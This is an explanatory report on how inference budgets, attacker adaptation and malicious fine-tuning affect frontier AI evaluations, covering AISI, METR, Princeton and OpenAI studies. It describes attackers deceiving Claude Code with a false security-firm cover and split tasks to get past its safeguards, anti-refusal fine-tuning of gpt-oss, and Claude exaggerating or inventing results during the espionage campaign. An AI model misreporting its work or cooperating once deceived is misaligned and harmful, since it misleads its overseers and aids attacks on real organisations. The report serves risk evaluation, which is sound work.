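*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, June 2026), a study by a team at AISI, tested whether larger token budgets improve performance on tasks other than hacking. The team ran three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three OpenAI models (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4) on five benchmarks. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro test software work, FrontierMath tests advanced mathematics, HealthBench tests responses to medical conversations, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many fields. The study also reused AISI's results on 71 short hacking tasks, with a cap of 50 million tokens, and on one long simulated attack, with a cap of 100 million. Those tests covered a different selection of models, which brought the total to 12.

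On the five main benchmarks, all models ran in the same simple scaffold and made five attempts at each task under each of two conditions. Within an attempt, the model could submit up to 999 answers. In the no-feedback condition, it was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other condition, it was told whether each answer was right, and the attempt ended with the first fully correct one. A separate model stopped attempts that kept producing the same answer.

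The table gives the average gain between the usual published budget and the cap in this study, with both feedback conditions combined. Where published budgets vary, the gain is measured from the largest. The last column gives the average gain per doubling of the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
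| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little left to gain on either software benchmark from budgets larger than the usual ones. For TerminalBench, that conclusion depends on the starting budget. The budget grew by only about a third, and the gain per doubling was almost as large as on FrontierMath. All six models were still improving at the cap. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports a gain of about 25% on the software tasks when the budget reaches 10 million.

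The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because the study used only 12 FrontierMath problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 percentage points, so the average gain is less than one and a half problems. Gains also varied widely between models.

The researchers counted a curve as flat if it rose by less than one point for each tenfold increase in tokens. Every model's curve on HealthBench flattened within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. On the short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other three benchmarks gave mixed results. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the newer ones generally continued to improve.

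Telling the model whether its answer was right mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, where allowing more submissions after the first added 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the extra submissions added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no significant difference on the other three benchmarks.

The scores without feedback are still generous, because an attempt counted as a success if any of its submissions was right, although a real user would not know which one to trust. This is much like pass@k with a perfect checker. When the researchers counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

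McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. For this comparison, they converted HealthBench's graded scores into passes and failures. At the cap, using ten attempts raised the average success rate from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam and from 50% to 78% on HealthBench. HealthBench benefited most from repeated attempts, even though making a single attempt longer barely helped. An evaluator who saw only the flat curve for single attempts might wrongly conclude that more tokens could not help.

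Ten attempts added 6 points on TerminalBench and about 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro. These tasks take many steps, so a short attempt may end before the model makes much progress. Newer models gained less from repeated attempts, and on FrontierMath three of them did better with one long attempt.

### Simulated attacks on whole networks

The short hacking tasks test skills in isolation. To test longer operations, AISI built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. The best known, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. No model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test that stopped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks.

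In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the whole attack. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens, and finished 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos was still improving when it reached the token limit, and AISI expected a larger budget to raise its score.

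With 3 successes in 10 attempts, the estimator gives a pass@3 (the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds) of 1 − 35/120, or 71%, compared with 30% for a single attempt. This applies only if each attempt starts with a fresh network and nobody responds to the failures. AISI's range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model started with access to the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has network access.

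AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, though *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* gives the figure as 2. With only ten attempts each, Mythos Preview's rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could be chance, but its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Because that improvement came from a new version of the model, it isn't evidence about the effect of using more tokens.

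In McFadyen and colleagues' analysis, the newer version's average number of completed steps levelled off before the limit of 100 million tokens, at a high level but short of all 32. Three of the five models they examined on this range were still improving at the limit. AISI nonetheless expected performance to improve beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models.

Developers cannot cap the token budget of an open-weight model. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint assessment that used a 32-step intrusion into a simulated network. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) discusses the assessment and concludes that a small set of closed models are no longer the only ones that can carry out such an intrusion from start to finish against a weakly defended company.

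### Evidence that performance levels off

METR found much smaller gains from extra tokens on its own tasks, which are mainly in software engineering. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in late 2025, it allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget yet. METR found that the model used the budget productively but gained only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. It judged that the other models in the comparison were also unlikely to benefit from more tokens. The token counts are not directly comparable with AISI's, because technical limits made METR's scaffold use extra tokens for each action.

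A later check had a similar result. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming scaffold. Performance had not clearly levelled off at 8 million tokens, so METR repeated the measurement with 32 million. In preliminary results, the time horizon barely changed.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) looked for the same effect across many models. The analysis came out of a fellowship with the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, and may not represent the institute's view. The team has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Such a limit would be less useful if people could make up for a smaller training run by letting the model generate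 more tokens.

Ruiloba Portilla grouped published results from four benchmarks by the number of tokens used and averaged the ten best scores in each group. In every release period studied, scores rose with the number of tokens and then levelled off. Models trained with more compute scored higher at any given number of tokens.

From the same data, Ruiloba Portilla estimated that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as many tokens (1.4 orders of magnitude) to reach the same score. The example behind this estimate is a score of 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens to reach it, while models with ten times the training compute needed 111,300. But the ratio of those numbers is only about 14 (1.2 orders of magnitude). Either figure fits an earlier estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson of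 between one and two orders of magnitude.

The exchange rate also varies with the task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two open-weight models from OpenAI, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from extra tokens on a scientific programming benchmark, but the smaller one gained more on another benchmark.

These comparisons are mostly between different models, so they don't show how much one model could improve as its token budget grows. A model that writes very long answers might score badly for some other reason. The analysis also leaves out repeated attempts, as Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges, and it relies on outside estimates of training compute for most closed models.

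### How far the findings conflict

Much of the apparent conflict with Ruiloba Portilla's results comes from differences in scale. Ruiloba Portilla's token counts appear to be totals for a full run of a benchmark, so 1.6 million tokens on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would be roughly 8,000 per question. AISI gave models thousands of times as much for a single hacking task. Performance can level off on exam questions with the smaller budget and keep rising on long attacks with the larger one. The two analyses agree on one trend, since Ruiloba Portilla found that newer models can generally use more tokens before they stop improving.

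METR's results are harder to reconcile with AISI's, because both organisations tested agents on long tasks and some of the models were equally recent. AISI suggests that task length explains the difference. It identified the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens for each of 211 METR tasks and 78 of its own, and found that tasks that would take a skilled human longer required more tokens. If most of METR's tasks need fewer than 5 million tokens, a larger budget can help only with the few that need more.

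The general pattern is plausible, but the numbers are rough. AISI says a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens and a one-hour task takes millions. It also says that token use follows a power law in the time a human would need, with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0. At that rate, a task 60 times as long should need at most about 60 times as many tokens, but going from thousands to millions suggests a much steeper rise. AISI had not yet published the full analysis behind these figures.

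Feedback could be another cause. In AISI's hacking tests, the models found out when they had succeeded and could keep trying if they hadn't. METR's agents had to judge for themselves when their work was good enough to submit, and Opus 4.5 once submitted a solution after recognising that it wasn't very good. Nobody has run METR's tasks with and without this feedback on the same models, so the size of the effect is unknown.

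Performance on software tasks does not always level off early as the token budget grows. AISI cites an Epoch AI benchmark, MirrorCode, in which models rebuild an existing program from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not on work that would take a human engineer weeks. So METR's result is good evidence that a larger budget would not have changed its estimates for the models it tested, but it should not be extended to much longer projects.

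The main unanswered question is where the curves for long attacks level off. Ruiloba Portilla found limits using short questions, and AISI's published range tests stopped at 100 million tokens, when several models were still improving. AISI is trying to find a minimum informative budget for each evaluation, which it would do by raising the budget until the model stops solving new tasks.

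## Attackers with more time than evaluators

However large a token budget evaluators choose, they have to stop testing on some date. Attackers can go on working with the same model for months, improving its prompts, its scaffold and, if they have the weights, the model itself. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how far an attacker could get with less than $36 of computing time. (Boyi Wei of Princeton, who led this study, is not the Wei of the chain-of-thought paper.)

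The attacker in the study can see whether an attack worked, but gets no help from human experts, outside information or stronger models. The researchers excluded such help because it would make it harder to tell how much the model contributed to the harm, which can matter for legal liability. Real attackers have no reason to refuse it, so the results probably understate what a skilled group could do with the same model.

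### What the attacker can change

The study gives the attacker five "degrees of freedom":

- Repeated sampling makes fresh attempts at the same task.
- More rounds let the agent take more actions within one attempt.
- Iterative prompt refinement has the model read its last failed attempt and add advice to the prompt for the next one.
- Self-training fine-tunes the model on its own successful attempts at practice tasks.
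- Iterative workflow refinement has the model rewrite the scaffold's main loop, then keeps the version that does best on practice tasks.

Which of these methods are useful depends on the target. A stateful environment keeps the effects of earlier actions. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, and the attacker can't undo the lock and try again. In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can start again as often as they like, as when analysing a program on their own computer. Repeated sampling and prompt refinement need a non-stateful environment. Self-training and workflow refinement happen before the attack, so an attacker can use them even when there will be only one chance at the real target.

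Wei and colleagues argue that hacking is unusually well suited to this kind of improvement, because success is easy to recognise and can pay for a lot of computing time.

### Eight GPU-hours

The researchers ran Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model with 32 billion weights, in an existing scaffold for hacking puzzles. The main test was InterCode CTF, a set of 100 puzzles from a competition for high-school students. In each puzzle, the agent has to find a hidden piece of text, and the scaffold checks its answer. The researchers dropped 10 puzzles that didn't work, mostly because the servers had gone offline. They used 54 of the rest for practice and the other 36 for the test.

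The researchers set the budget at 8 GPU-hours, meaning eight hours on a single H100, one of Nvidia's data-centre chips, or about two hours on the four chips they used to run the model. With 20 rounds allowed, the unmodified agent had a pass@1 (the share of puzzles solved in a single attempt) of 0.58, or about 21 of the 36 puzzles. The best method raised this by more than 40%, to at least 0.81, or about 29 puzzles.

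The paper shows the scores at the full budget only in charts, but it also gives the number of failures for each method. The table's figures for puzzles solved are calculated from those numbers. All of these configurations fit within the budget.

| Method | Puzzles solved, of 36 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent, one attempt (two baselines) | 19.8 or 20.9 | 55% or 58% |
| 30 rounds instead of 20, one attempt | 20.9 | 58% |
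| Self-training, one attempt | 19.2 | 53% |
| Workflow refinement, two iterations, one attempt | 22.8 | 63% |
| Ten attempts with the same prompt | 29.0 | 81% |
| Ten attempts with prompt refinement | 29.3 | 81% |

Most of the gain came from repeated attempts. Wei and colleagues call prompt refinement the riskiest method, but its lead over repeated sampling fell from 0.9 puzzles after five attempts to 0.3 after ten. They report that prompt refinement cut failures by 58.6% and repeated sampling by 53.6%, but those percentages use the two different baselines in the table. If both methods are measured from the better baseline, prompt refinement cut failures by 55.6%.

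Self-training is harder to judge. According to the paper's text, a model trained for five passes over 33 successful attempts consistently beat the original on the test puzzles, but the failure counts indicate that it solved slightly fewer. With so little training data, either result could be noise. Self-training also used 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours and made the model's attempts more alike, which reduces the benefit of making many.

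The headline figure compares many attempts with one, but developers usually test with more than one. According to the paper, OpenAI had reported results for 12 attempts in its hacking tests of o3, and Anthropic for 30 in its tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer who made that many attempts here would have found most of the gain. But none of the earlier evaluations the paper lists had tried prompt refinement, self-training or workflow refinement. At a minimum, the paper asks evaluators to raise the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops rising, and to publish evidence that it has stopped.

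There are other reasons to be cautious about the 40% figure. On two harder sets of puzzles, the same agent solved only about 3% and 6.5% in one attempt. Repeated attempts helped there too, but the researchers made the fixed-budget comparison only on the easy set. Their error bars cover variation between runs but not the choice of puzzles, which matters when there are only 36. The practice puzzles also came from the same competition as the test puzzles, whereas a real attacker would have to build a good imitation of the target.

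Still, $36 is a tiny budget. The study suggests that testing only the unmodified agent understates what even an attacker with little money or skill can achieve, at least when the attacker can start over after each failure.

### How long evaluators get

The time that outside evaluators get before a release varies widely, and developers do not always publish it. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. These accounts came from unnamed people, but if the one about GPT-4's capabilities is right, a week would not have been enough to find them.

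METR is among the best-known outside evaluators, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that it has about 30 staff. The large AI companies give it free computing credits but no money. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that, because of limited capacity, METR may measure models some time after their release and may skip some releases.

METR examined OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. The evaluation covered two dangers, the automation of AI research and models that copy themselves and evade control, but not whether the model was aligned with its developer's intentions. METR had already judged that small steps beyond GPT-5 were very unlikely to be dangerous in these ways, so it asked whether the new model was such a step, and then extended the trend to cover the next six months. It did not try to find everything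 the model could ever do.

This is a sensible way to use limited time, and readers can see from the six-month limit when the conclusion goes out of date. But the forecast holds only if the trend continues, and a much better scaffold might break it.

Evaluators have since obtained more time and better access, though mostly for studies of whole companies. METR (2025) announced a plan to assess each AI company periodically instead of concentrating on single models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR had published its first such study by June 2026, which used the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

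METR then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so the work was not a safety test of a particular release. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says METR had access to internal test scores, information about training, and interviews with staff. This access was limited, but METR said that Anthropic shared much more than it had expected. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of what METR considered most useful to its conclusions, so the public saw little of the evidence.

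A rough calculation shows how much more time users can spend testing a model than evaluators can. If all 30 of METR's staff had spent those 11 weeks working 40 hours a week on one model, they would have put in 13,200 hours. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If one in 10,000 of them spent an hour trying to find out what the model could be made to do, they would put in 80,000 hours in the first week.

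The comparison overstates the users' advantage. They would spend most of those hours repeating what others had already tried, and few would have METR's skills. But their discoveries add up, because once one person publishes a trick, everyone else can use it, including the attackers.

Individual users can also spend a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median AI use among the company's own researchers in October 2026 was worth $2,400 a day at customer prices, and that the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000 a day. AISI paid an average of $10 for a hacking attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens, so $23,000 would buy 2,300 attempts. OpenAI's researchers are not attackers and do not pay customer prices. A criminal might struggle to spend that much without drawing attention, but it is a small sum for a state.

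### What evaluators have that attackers lack

Evaluators may get access that the public does not, which can make up for some of the time they lack. A developer can give them a version of the model that does not refuse dangerous requests, as OpenAI did for the experts in its early biological tests. It can also let them fine-tune the model and read its raw reasoning, when users see only a summary or nothing.

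Evaluators with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests don't need to trick it into cooperating. Someone attacking through a hosted service has to keep finding such tricks, and may lose their account when one fails. This advantage helps evaluators test a claim that a model can't do something dangerous, but they don't have it over an attacker who can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing.

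Access to raw reasoning may be more useful, because it helps evaluators work out why an attempt failed. The failure counts in the Princeton study suggest how much evaluators can diagnose even without it. In an average run, the unmodified agent solved 19.8 of the 36 puzzles. In another 2.9, the scaffold could not read the format of the model's output, and in 7.3 the model was still working when it ran out of rounds.

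An evaluator might reasonably guess that better software would fix the format errors and bring the total to 22.7. Workflow refinement reached 22.8. If the agent could also solve every puzzle on which it had run out of rounds, the total would be 30.0. Ten attempts with prompt refinement reached 29.3.

The match is closer than the method justifies. Workflow refinement removed the format errors, but the new agent ran out of rounds more often, so it did not simply solve those 2.9 puzzles. Still, the exercise shows how an evaluator with two days and good records could estimate gains that would take much longer to produce. The method works only for failures with a recognisable cause. If a model fails because it does not know something, an evaluator cannot tell from its reasoning whether a future tool could supply the missing knowledge.

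Fine-tuning is the advantage least certain to help in a short evaluation, because it needs suitable training data and takes time. The self-training result illustrates the risk, since an evaluator who used most of the budget on self-training and found no improvement would have learned little about the model.

So these advantages probably make up for the extra time of attackers who have little money and reach the model through an ordinary account, provided that evaluators also make many attempts. They may also be enough when the target allows only one try, since an attacker can't turn a 5% success rate into a near-certainty by trying repeatedly. They are unlikely to be enough against a state, which can hire its own experts, build private tools and practise for a year on a copy of the target. Attackers who use an open-weight model have most of the same advantages as evaluators.

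### The espionage campaign of 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic, which had detected the activity in mid-September, called the group GTG-1002 and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it.

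The attackers had built a scaffold that connected Claude to standard security tools and divided each operation into smaller jobs. They told Claude it was working for a legitimate security company, and the separate jobs looked harmless without the wider context. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It also reported that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have found passwords that did not work, so people had to check its claims.

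Security researchers doubted parts of this account. Anthropic did not publish the technical traces other companies would need to look for the same attackers, or evidence that would let outsiders check who they were. Dan Tentler, who runs a security firm, asked in Ars Technica why attackers should get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others pointed out that the tools were ordinary and the success rate low. Anthropic also first reported thousands of requests per second, then had to correct its announcement to thousands of requests, often several per second.

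The 80% to 90% figure is the hardest to interpret. Scanning a network takes many small steps, and software has automated much of that work for decades, so an AI could do most of the steps while people made all the difficult choices. Anthropic gave no success rate per attempt and no comparison with what the same group could do without Claude.

The campaign does not clearly exceed any published pre-release finding. Anthropic had not claimed that Claude was unable to help with such attacks, and it had no cyber capability threshold that the campaign could have crossed. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had shown in January 2025 that language models with a purpose-built toolkit could carry out multi-step attacks on simulated networks. Claude's safeguards failed when it was deceived into cooperating, but a claim that a model lacks a capability does not rely on safeguards.

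Anthropic wrote that it had expected such abilities to grow, but that the speed of the change stood out. The company could see its own test results and its users' activity, and was still somewhat surprised by how extensively the attackers used the model. If the account is broadly right, a well-organised group took a released model, added standard tools and its own scaffold, and had the model working against real targets before anyone stopped the group. This required people with the time to put the parts together, but no new scientific idea.

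### Running out of hard tests

More time helps evaluators only if they have tests that the model can fail, and few public tests of hacking are still hard enough. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports a claim by David Slater, a co-founder of the security firm Armadin, that the firm's agents beat every public cyber benchmark within four weeks. Armadin has a commercial interest in saying so, but models usually do come to beat such tests.

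METR had the same problem with its time horizons, which it normally reports for a 50% success rate. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs some tasks that the model solves and some that it fails. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that even its enlarged set had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. When it tested Claude Opus 4.6 soon afterwards, it estimated a horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long people would take to do them.

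An inability claim depends on the upper end of that interval. If a developer had set its threshold at 40 hours, the central estimate would be comfortably below it, but the test could not rule out that the model had already crossed it. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes David Rein of METR urging readers to take the warnings about noise literally.

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models on abilities that could speed up AI research, and the rest of its title adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks far longer than the old ones and others that were more open-ended. Some abilities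 were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that required judgement. When METR had them design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

These open-ended tasks are hard enough for METR to measure agents' capabilities again, but grading them takes more of its staff's already limited time. A program can check in seconds whether an agent has found a hidden piece of text, but an experienced researcher has to read a proposed evaluation to decide whether it is any good.

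Some critics think that the old tests made models look too capable. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmarks favour neat tasks with clear answers, and that real work is much messier. OpenAI's internal figures give him some support. In October 2026, its agents working on their own completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

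This objection is fair for forecasts about research or office work, but it is less reassuring about hacking, where the attacker often has a clear goal and a quick way to check whether it has been reached. The weakness in judgement that METR found would matter more in choosing targets or staying unnoticed, and the people behind GTG-1002 made the most important decisions themselves.

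## Fine-tuning by others after release

Self-training in the Princeton hacking study cost less than $36 and changed little. Someone with more money and skill can train an open-weight model much further, and its developer cannot monitor this or recall the copies. In August 2025, OpenAI was about to publish two models. To test how far such an attacker could get with the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

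Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, call this malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is weak evidence of how a copy will behave once someone has trained it to stop refusing. In the notation used earlier, those tests covered only the released weights, w₀, while OpenAI searched for the most dangerous w that an attacker could reach.

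### The attacker OpenAI had in mind

The imagined attacker knows machine learning, can collect specialist training data and has good software for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it attempt tasks and strengthening the behavior that earns a reward. The attacker also has a seven-figure dollar budget for GPU time, but lacks the expertise and computing power to train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

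That last restriction is probably more about expertise than money. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the original training run took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, the run would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum.

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) says that developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated. If that is right, OpenAI was more explicit here than is usual. Zhang proposes that developers specify six attributes: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. OpenAI's description covers skill and money but sets no time horizon, which is a serious gap for weights that may circulate for years.

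The attacker also needs more skill than the user described in OpenAI's capability threshold. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it. A novice could not do this kind of fine-tuning, so novices would get help from the tuned model only if a skilled group made it and passed it on.

### Two kinds of training

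Anti-refusal training rewards the model for complying with unsafe requests. OpenAI found that this training could bring refusals close to 0% without lowering scores on general benchmarks.

Domain-specific training is meant to make the model better at the dangerous work itself. For biology, OpenAI combined specialist questions with practice in web browsing. It also trained gpt-oss to find errors that its o3 model had inserted into laboratory protocols, because early experiments suggested that gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at this kind of task. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on hacking puzzles.

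The main strength of the test is that OpenAI used its in-house training software, since few outsiders are likely to have better tools for reinforcement learning. But gpt-oss had already been through a lot of reinforcement learning, so OpenAI expected improvements in specific areas and no dramatic change in general ability.

### The biology results

The main point of comparison was o3 with its refusals removed, because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The others were three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The table gives the results on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

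| Test | What it covers | Expert baseline | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on know-how that is rarely written down | 80% | 1 point higher | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | Within the margin of error of all three |
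| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in experts' unpublished protocols | 36.4% | Lower | Significantly above all three |

The released model's score on the long-answer test was a poor measure of its ability. The model scored zero because it refused to answer, and after the training it beat the expert baseline.

The one-point lead over o3 on Tacit Knowledge is too small to mean much. Wallace and colleagues tested a copy of the model saved shortly before the final version. OpenAI used the final version for the model card and reports o3 ahead on the same test. Zhang also reports o3 ahead, by 1.2 points.

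SecureBio, a non-profit that assesses risks from biotechnology, helped to run four further tests. On average, the tuned versions of gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The summary that tuned gpt-oss is "below o3" therefore fits OpenAI's tests better than these four. But SecureBio's wider assessment, which also included longer design tasks and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, placed the model below o3 in reliability and depth.

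OpenAI also tried consensus voting, in which it submitted the most common of several independent answers, but this did not improve performance on the test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. A reliable way to check the answers might still have helped, but in biology checking an answer can require a laboratory experiment.

### What web browsing added

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the model no longer refusing and being able to browse the web. The released gpt-oss could already use a browser, but OpenAI trained it further to browse because browsing had substantially raised scores on biology risk tests in its earlier work. During this training, the model alternated between reasoning, searching and reading the results.

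Retrieval is especially useful to a model that knows relatively few facts. Without a browser, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of a set of short factual questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly. Its training data also stops at June 2024. Some of the biology questions are so obscure that a person would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field to answer them. A browser can supply facts that the model never learned, possibly including some that OpenAI filtered out of its training data.

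A model that can browse can also look up the answers to the test. For ProtocolQA, OpenAI blocked websites that might contain them, used a classifier to flag possible cheating, and had people review the flagged cases. That makes sense for measuring whether the model can spot an error by itself, but an attacker following a published protocol could look up the correct version. The score may understate what the model can do with the open web.

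TroubleshootingBench largely avoids this problem, because experts wrote its protocols from their own laboratory work and the procedures are not online. OpenAI set its indicative threshold at 36.4%, the 80th percentile of 12 experts' scores, and every model scored below it. These results are better evidence than ProtocolQA that the models lacked hands-on knowledge, although the set has only 52 protocols.

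Browsing also makes the comparison between models uneven, because OpenAI ran the three other open models without it. As a rough substitute, OpenAI tested Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI found that on most of the tests, some other open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss without browsing.

OpenAI measured how much browsing helped the model using the tools and web content available in mid-2025. A year later, an attacker could connect the same model to a better search system without any fine-tuning.

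### The cyber results

Fine-tuning helped much less in cybersecurity. OpenAI trained the model on 264 puzzles, including high-school and college-level ones, and held back professional-level puzzles for the test. The tuned model did slightly better on those than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. The tuned model scored 3 points below o3.

OpenAI also used five simulated networks, four of them easy and one of medium difficulty. Every model scored zero without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that models sometimes succeeded with hints, but OpenAI reports in the model card that no model solved any scenario even with them.

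The causes of the improvement in biology were mostly absent in the cyber tests. The original model never refused on these tests, so anti-refusal training had no refusals to remove. Even after training with a browser, the model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing found something helpful only 4% of the time.

OpenAI also fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful solutions from a precursor of o3, had the model propose several possible next actions and pick the best, and looked at the effect of repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues report that none of these methods added more than four percentage points.

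For repeated attempts, that is hard to square with their own estimate of what many more would do. They fit the curve

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α),

where p is the success rate of a single attempt and α allows for attempts that resemble one another. If α is 1, this is the ordinary formula for independent attempts. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. The fitted curve reaches 75% on the professional puzzles after 367 attempts.

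The estimate is rough because it uses one success rate for puzzles of different difficulty, and Wallace and colleagues call it naive. They accept that a well-resourced attacker could make this many attempts in private, for example when searching open-source code for flaws, though probably not on a live network. The published score is for only 12 attempts, but the imagined attacker can afford far more, since even $1 million would pay for 367 attempts at one puzzle, at about $2,700 per attempt.

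Most of the failures had little to do with hacking skill. The model misjudged time limits, waited on slow commands, dropped promising approaches too early, or gave up and guessed. Wallace and colleagues use these failures to explain why training on hacking puzzles made so little difference. A better scaffold might correct some of them without any training, which is a reason to doubt that the cyber scores are close to an upper bound. The researchers list their simple scaffolds as a limitation and cite earlier work in which scaffolds that divide tasks among several agents did better.

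### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked highly urgent.

In October 2025, METR published its own account of the review. METR had made 17 recommendations, six of them highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on the other three biology tests then in use. A model that also passed ProtocolQA would have been hard to rate below High.

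METR asked OpenAI to check that ProtocolQA was reliable and to train gpt-oss on more material of the same kind. An earlier version of the test overestimated performance, so OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. It also added the protocols with deliberate errors to the training data. In response to other requests, it described its hypothetical attacker more clearly, separated refusals from real failures, and showed how some scores changed with more attempts.

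The remaining urgent request was for clear criteria for rating a model as High. OpenAI replied that it makes a holistic judgement. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR therefore considers this recommendation only partly addressed.

This is the most important remaining doubt, because outsiders do not know the threshold that the tuned model had to stay below. They know that OpenAI placed o3 below it and that METR described o3 as close to it, but they cannot calculate how far below it the tuned gpt-oss was.

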